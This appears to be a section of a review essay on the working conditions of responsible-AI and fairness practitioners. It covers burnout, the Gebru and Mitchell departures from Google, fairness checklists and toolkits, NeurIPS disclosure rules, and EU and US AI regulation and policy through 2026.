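Margaret Mitchell had spent two years at Google when she began having regular breakdowns and took medical leave for stress. Heikkilä (2022) told her story in *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, an MIT Technology Review article, and quoted Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, as saying that burnout was becoming more common in responsible-AI teams. Rumman Chowdhury, who then led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, had also burned out. She said it almost felt as if "you can't take a break", according to IAPP's summary of the article, *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022). Some companies had started offering responsible-AI staff extra pay and mental health support.

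Part of the strain comes from the subject itself. In a newsletter about the same interviews, reposted by the trade association CompTIA, Heikkilä gave examples such as an image classifier that labelled Black people as gorillas and software that made pornographic videos of women without their consent. She wrote that such work could be especially taxing for people from marginalised groups. They may have to spend the day looking at insults aimed at people like themselves, which is rare in technical work such as fixing slow web pages.

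Understaffing adds to the strain. Deng and colleagues, citing six studies in their 2026 review, write that staff shortages are a major driver of burnout because people take on work beyond their formal roles. In other studies, practitioners said many colleagues avoided responsible AI in favor of better-resourced work. That would add to the workload of those who stayed and might lead some of them to leave.

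Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), describes a related problem, emotional and moral fatigue. One interviewee was tired of bringing up fairness in meetings that always ended with performance targets and deadlines. Another said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." Malone-Gawu concludes that the burden was greater for women and racial minorities.

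The dissertation reports nine interviewees, although its participant table lists ten. Nine people can describe an experience and suggest reasons for it, but they can't show how common it is. Malone-Gawu found them through professional contacts, LinkedIn and referrals. Even in a random sample of nine, if three people had reported fatigue, the true share among all practitioners could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Comparing groups within such a small sample is even less reliable, and readers can't check who belonged to which group because the participant table gives only job titles.

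The work can also be satisfying. Most of the 11 recommender-system engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed found it somewhat stressful to balance fairness with their other duties, but most also considered it an important part of the job. One described it as "tiring but really rewarding". Another had read about the harm done by COMPAS and wanted to prevent something similar. These engineers spent no more than a tenth of their time on fairness and could return to work that their managers valued, which full-time specialists often cannot do.

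No study appears to have compared champions with colleagues who have similar jobs, seniority and workloads. Researchers would need to follow both groups for several years and record promotions, pay, sick leave and departures. Without this comparison, they cannot separate the effects of fairness work from those of working at an understaffed technology company with constant deadlines. People who volunteer to fix other people's problems may also be more likely to overwork, whether or not those problems involve fairness.

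### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell from Google

The best-known case began in 2020, when Timnit Gebru, Mitchell's co-lead, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models, including their environmental impact and biases. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had reviewed it and what their objections were, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions.

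On 2 December 2020, Gebru announced that Google had fired her. She said she had never resigned, but a manager had written to her that the company accepted her resignation, effective immediately. The manager also objected to an email in which she had criticised Google's diversity efforts.

Google gave a different account. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff that Gebru had set conditions for staying, that the company had declined them, and that it respected her decision to resign. He said the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. A week later, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised a review and apologised that the events had led some employees to question their place at Google, but he did not say that Google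 had fired her.

Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions, that Google rejected them and that it ended her employment before she had agreed to a leaving date. They disagree about whether she resigned and whether the objections to the paper were scientific. Among later accounts, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) says Google fired Gebru while she was trying to publish the disputed paper, whereas Ali and colleagues refer more cautiously to her "departure".

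The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021 with four names on it, one of them a pseudonym. According to its acknowledgements, it had seven authors, some of whom removed their names because their employer required it.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. She had also emailed the company's leaders about designing AI with the bigger picture in mind, according to VentureBeat's *Techno-utopianism in the workplace and the threat of excessive automation*. In January 2021, Google locked her out of her work account and began an investigation. News reports said she had used a program to search her messages for evidence that Gebru had suffered discrimination.

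Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence of discrimination. The order of events makes retaliation a reasonable suspicion but does not prove it. To test this, an outsider would need to know how Google had treated other employees who moved similar files without criticising the company.

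Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Gebru as evidence of what can happen to people from marginalised backgrounds who work in this field. Her departure became a warning, but their study does not establish how many people kept quiet because of it, since they did not compare how often employees raised problems before and after she left in December 2020.

Both women continued their careers. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute a year after leaving Google, and Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face before testifying to the Senate. But both already had international reputations, and journalists around the world had covered their cases. A man interviewed by Widder and colleagues, who worked on software for the aid sector, had no such protection. After he raised an ethical concern, a director told him that he could not be fired under his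 contract, but that the sector was small and his career in it was "pretty much over".

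## Rules, roles and tools that move the work to organisations

An employee who asks on her own to delay a launch takes a personal risk. If her company requires a fairness test before every launch, she only has to point out that nobody has run it. Companies, conferences and governments have tried to create such requirements, and some have since withdrawn them.

### Jobs, routines and documents in companies

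In studies from before 2023, fairness testing usually began with a public incident or a persistent individual. Some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for bias. In the more recent studies, Deng and colleagues found that more companies had hired staff for fairness testing and set a procedure for it. Specialists had built testing pipelines, so nobody had to invent a method for each product. In one of the 161 studies in the review, Voria and colleagues found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools.

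Several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that look for bias while they are still deciding what problem a model should solve, when changes are easy to make. User researchers increasingly take part, and bring evidence from customers that a test set would not contain.

Before 2023, many company teams did not document fairness work at all. Some now record how each model performed and keep databases of failures reported by users. Two of the studies found that good documentation of model evaluations counted towards employees' performance targets. This is one of the few arrangements in the literature through which fairness work earns credit that managers can see.

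However, teams can meet the target by documenting a gap between groups without closing it. Deng and colleagues also found that standards differed between teams, that it was often unclear who had to keep the records, and that models changed faster than people could describe them. Some practitioners feared that documentation would become something teams did only for compliance.

A few teams have applied the same approach to data workers by writing guidelines on fair pay, revising their pay structures or offering mental health support. But annotators usually work through an outside vendor and still have few ways to tell the AI team that its instructions are biased.

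Understaffing weakens all these routines. Senior managers tend to hire for product development, and engineers who could test for fairness are often needed to build the main model. With little time before a release, specialists run superficial tests and skip analysis they wanted to do. Practitioners in several studies worried that their process was turning into box-ticking for this reason. A company can therefore have a fairness role, a procedure and a completed report and still learn little about its product.

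The trend towards formal roles is probably real, since it appears in studies of many companies. Its size is harder to judge because, once these jobs existed, researchers could recruit the people who held them, and those people by definition work at companies that have such roles.

### Checklists and software toolkits

A checklist turns a general aim into questions that a team must answer at a given point, such as whether it has compared error rates across groups. Early studies found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, Madaio and colleagues had seen data scientists and product managers rewrite the items to suit their own products and add them to tools they already used. Staff need time to adapt a checklist in this way.

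The main weakness of such guidance is its general wording. More than 100 of the 161 studies reported that policies, guidelines or tools were too abstract for the particular product or stage of development. A team that compares results for men and women can truthfully tick the checklist item on error rates, even if the product fails older users. A more specific checklist would catch this failure but would suit fewer products.

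Toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool let developers compare a model's results across groups without writing the code from scratch. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of such software. Since 2023, studies have found people using it routinely, often to audit products, and adapting it to their own systems.

Fairness toolkits leave the choice of metric to users, and interview studies from 2021 to 2025 found people who wanted to use the toolkits but did not understand how the metrics differed. In one study, some participants thought that deleting the sex column would be enough to remove bias. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

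Toolkits also concentrate on a model's predictions and offer less help with labelling data or choosing which information the model should use. As a result, they tend to reveal a problem after the team has made its most expensive decisions. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed something designed for a particular application, field or stage of development. One proposed Farsight, which helps people anticipate harms while they are writing prompts for a language model. Its designers developed it with ten practitioners. Involving future users makes a tool more likely to fit their work, but they still need time to use it.

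### Stories for people who see no problem

Checklists and toolkits do little for a data scientist who believes her project raises no fairness issues. Nahar and colleagues saw templates, training and coaching fail to change that belief at one organisation. They then built a system that writes fictional stories about the user's own product, like the one about the neglected accessibility lift.

The user describes the product, its purpose and a typical use. A language model then lists people the product might affect, including some its developers would probably overlook. It pairs these people with types of harm, drafts a story for each pair, and rewrites the drafts to make them less predictable. Further steps select unusual stories, add concrete detail and pick the two most severe. For comparison, the researchers also used a single, simple instruction to ask the same model for stories of harm.

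They rated 120 stories of each kind, mostly with a language model whose judgments they had checked against their own. The tailored process produced surprising stories 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the simple instruction, and almost all of its stories were severe. Its stories were relevant slightly less often, 89% compared with 98%, because some were too dramatic to be believable.

The researchers then tested the stories on practitioners. They advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation in general, to avoid attracting only enthusiasts, and screened 291 responses. They analysed results from 29 people, five of whom were already champions. Each participant examined a project of their own, using questions from Microsoft's responsible-AI assessment guide. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second task, which covered a different fairness goal, the researchers randomly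 assigned participants either simple or tailored stories.

| Average per participant | Simple stories | Tailored stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

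People who read tailored stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who read simple ones, and found more than four times as many new categories of harm. The groups had differed before anyone saw a story, but the difference in time remained large after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had spent on the first task.

The increase in time is an imperfect measure of how much more participants thought, because part of it was reading. Participants could ask for extra stories, and one man spent 31 minutes working through five. The new categories of harm are better evidence, since reading alone would not add them to the list. But a participant could have taken a harm directly from a story, and the study did not check how likely the listed harms were to occur.

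One participant who worked on code generation began by dismissing responsible AI, saying that the well-known case of software that predicts reoffending had nothing to do with his field. He spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the tailored stories, he called one very implausible but agreed that his model could work worse on code written by people who do not use English. He had thought of such faults as "just tool issues". The five champions, by contrast, did about equally well with either kind of story.

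Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants and nine replied. The six who had read tailored stories reported changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three who had read simple stories, one had changed nothing and the other two described only vague intentions or future plans. Because there were so few replies and all relied on self-reports, they cannot establish that the stories changed any product.

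The experiment shows that some apparent indifference comes from failing to imagine who might be harmed. But the setting was unusually favourable, because participants had an hour with a researcher and received a $35 gift card. In ordinary work, an engineer who thinks of two new harms still needs permission to spend a week investigating them.

### What NeurIPS asks of authors

Academic conferences have a simpler authority over researchers than companies do, because researchers who want to publish have to follow the submission rules. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its positive and negative broader impacts. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

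The average statement was 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. NeurIPS allowed authors to say the question was irrelevant, and about 10% did, though the rate depended heavily on the subject.

| Main subject of the paper | Authors who opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
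| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of theorists therefore wrote something, although the rules made it easy not to. Fairness was one of the most common topics, along with privacy, robustness and safety. Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a sample of 300 statements and found that 24% discussed bias. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from years without such a rule, and only two mentioned a possible negative effect. The samples differ, but a gap that large suggests that many authors can discuss fairness when asked for a statement.

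The statements were often thin. Words meaning "positive" appeared more often than words meaning "negative", and only 37% of statements used a word meaning "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using a word that means "positive". They also cite a survey in which just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. NeurIPS required the statements but set no standard for their quality.

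The statements also came late. An author who thinks about fairness only after finishing the experiments is unlikely to start again with different data. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, the analysis of the 300 statements, suggests writing them early, while researchers can still change direction.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss effects on society. The new checklist covered reproducibility, research ethics and limitations, and asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, giving fairness as one example. Authors could answer "no" without having their paper rejected for it.

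The change also meant that from 2021 any discussion of harm counted towards the page limit, which the 2020 statements had not, so it left less room for other material. NeurIPS added a page to compensate, but authors could use it for another experiment instead. Beygelzimer and colleagues instructed reviewers to reward candour about harms, though authors could not be sure that reviewers would.

The checklist is still compulsory in 2026. According to the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, authors should consider possible negative effects but don't need a separate section for them, and any discussion must fit within the paper's nine pages. Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers should also inspect models and datasets for suspected bias, state how well a dataset represents its intended population, and support any claim of diversity with evidence.

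Under the code, researchers who use crowdworkers or contractors "must respect the minimum hourly rate", but are only told they "should consider" suspected biases. NeurIPS can respond to violations by withdrawing a paper's publication status or informing the author's institution. It would be much harder to prove that a researcher failed to consider a suspected bias than that they paid less than the legal minimum.

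Ordinary reviewers can also refer a paper to ethics reviewers. Under the 2021 rules, ethics reviewers could only comment, and only the programme chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Many fairness teams in companies have a similar role, in that they can advise against a launch but not stop it.

Other venues have copied the checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 version and also expects authors to discuss limitations. This spreads the routine to another field, with the same weakness that authors assess their own work.

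### Giving datasets a place to be published

The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks addresses credit rather than disclosure. In *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, Vanschoren (2025) wrote that it was meant to give important datasets "the recognition and scrutiny they deserve". Its papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, so a student can list one on a CV as a NeurIPS publication. Even so, the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed felt that few venues prioritised dataset work.

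Since 2025, the track has also required authors to store their data in a lasting public repository and describe it in Croissant, a format that software can read. This should lead to fewer broken links, but curators who store only links to images for copyright reasons may have no right to deposit the images.

For 2026, the organisers added fields on a dataset's limitations, potential biases and intended use. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warned authors that reviewers would see a flag on any submission without these fields. The track provides an online editor and an automatic check that the metadata file is complete. The check does not show whether an author who wrote "no known biases" looked for any.

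These rules make fairness harder to ignore in a dataset paper, whether or not its authors care about it, but they do not fund the data. Zhao and colleagues recommend that funders support dataset maintenance as well as modelling research, and that the field treat long-term maintenance plans as contributions in their own right. They also want legal guides for curators who cannot afford a lawyer. They propose these measures because none of them depends on a curator's personal commitment.

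### Why law is a strong lever

A conference can refuse a paper but has no power over a product. A law can give fairness work a deadline, a responsible party and a penalty, which it usually lacks in a company. If a lender may not use a model until someone has tested it for discrimination, the test becomes part of the launch schedule, a named company is responsible for carrying it out, and a manager who wants to skip it has to consider the fine.

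Law can also offset the greater weight that the headline metric gives to large groups, because a ban on discrimination protects members of small groups as much as anyone else.

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners used four main arguments to win their leaders' support: fairness work could take less effort than the leaders feared, it would protect long-term profits and reputation, customers wanted it, and the law required it or soon would. The legal argument worked especially well in companies that already had compliance departments. Customer demand could also work, at least where the people a system treats badly are its customers.

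Many of the reviewed studies describe companies that wrote policies, hired staff or set aside money because they expected regulation. Postponing a law can therefore affect fairness work years before the first fine would have been due.

But a legal duty can produce paperwork instead of change. The reviewers cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on US employers after anti-discrimination laws were passed. The laws were vague about what compliance meant, so companies set up personnel offices and formal procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good faith even where treatment at work had not improved. Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy. It also seems to fit the organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare that require fairness tests but rarely assign anyone qualified to run them.

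To avoid this, Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found. A company would then have to explain why it launched a model with a 20-point gap, not just submit the test report. Regulators would also need enough expertise to recognise a poor explanation.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the most detailed data rules. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must use training and test data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

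The Act also addresses the shortage of group labels by allowing developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they cannot detect or correct bias with other data. Companies still have to choose a fairness metric and a maximum gap between groups, with technical standards to guide them, because the Act sets neither.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them because the standards were not ready. For uses such as hiring and credit, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. Supporters of a delay argue that companies cannot sensibly comply with requirements that nobody has specified. Opponents reply that people will meanwhile be refused jobs and loans by systems that no one has had to check under the Act. Both arguments have force, but a delay also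 removes the deadline that an employee who champions fairness can use to press her company to act.

In the United States, much of the legislation has come from states and cities, and it varies in what it demands.

- **New York City** has since July 2023 enforced a law on automated hiring tools. Employers must obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary that compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not say how large a gap is too large, and an employer that decides its tool plays only a minor role in hiring can conclude that the law does not apply.
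- **Illinois** amended its civil rights law, with effect from January 2026, to bar employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating.
- **Texas** has a law that took effect the same month and covers only intentional discrimination. A difference in results between groups is not enough to prove a violation.
- **Colorado** in 2024 passed a broad law requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, then postponed it before it took effect.

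The difference between Illinois and Texas matters for the lender in the earlier example, where nobody intended to reject qualified applicants from group B more often. The lender has much more reason to measure the gap under a law about effects than under a law about intent, which may even make it seem safer not to know.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued in the order that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. That objection is much stronger against a demand for equal outcomes where base rates differ than against a demand for equal accuracy, which requires a model to make fewer mistakes about the group it serves worst.

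### Cuts to teams

Some companies closed ethics teams while others made the work routine. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics group in the mass layoffs of November 2022. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a central office for responsible AI. Later that year Meta broke up its responsible-AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

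Companies have defended such moves by saying that specialists are more useful inside product teams. The evidence on late consultation gives this argument some support, because a specialist who attends planning meetings can influence a design before anyone builds it. Critics answer that the argument does not justify dismissing specialists, and that a specialist who reports to a product manager will find it harder to oppose that manager's launch.

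Researchers could address the dispute better by checking whether product teams gained the time, money and authority that the central team had held, since the number of teams closed cannot settle it. The literature that Deng and colleagues reviewed describes new roles and continuing understaffing in the same years, as one would expect if companies spread the duties more widely without adding enough people. Ali and colleagues had earlier found that specialists often lacked authority even when their teams were intact, so in some companies a closure may have removed advice that product teams were already free to ignore.

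### US federal policy since 2025

In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers, and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

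Supporters argue that taxpayers should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy for a political aim. The historical images were a real fault, and crude attempts to increase diversity can produce such faults. Critics say that "neutral" is too vague to test and that the order lets the government favour its own views. They also fear that companies will drop legitimate work on bias to protect their contracts.

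The order covers government purchases and does not forbid companies from comparing error rates across groups. A speech recogniser that makes more errors on one accent than another is inaccurate, so fixing it would fit the order's requirement for truthfulness. But a manager who wants to avoid controversy may not distinguish this work from what the order targets, so fairness specialists may have to describe their work as improving accuracy or reliability, much as some champions already did.

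The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, revise its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The guide, published in 2023, listed fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the features of trustworthy AI. The plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change. Its supporters saw these as political subjects that did not belong in a technical guide.

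The wording matters because companies use the guide. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which practitioners built it into their internal procedures. An engineer who cites this federal document when asking for a fairness test would have a weaker case if the passage disappeared. A company that had already adopted the test could keep it, since the guide never had legal force.

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of US computer science, began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including work on diversity and misinformation. It ended more than a thousand, and courts later ordered it to restore some. The agency argued that its programmes should create opportunities for everyone without favouring some groups. Researchers objected that it was stopping projects that had already passed expert review, sometimes partway through a doctoral student's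 training.

Those totals do not separate machine-learning fairness from other subjects, so they cannot show how much of it lost funding. Submissions to FAccT still rose in 2026, so research did not collapse immediately. But papers can appear a year or more after the grant that paid for them, and FAccT draws authors from many countries. The company studies do not help yet either, because the review's search ended a month after the executive order. Cancelled grants may most affect projects that take years and need new data, such as building a fair dataset, because a student can finish a paper on an existing benchmark without a grant.
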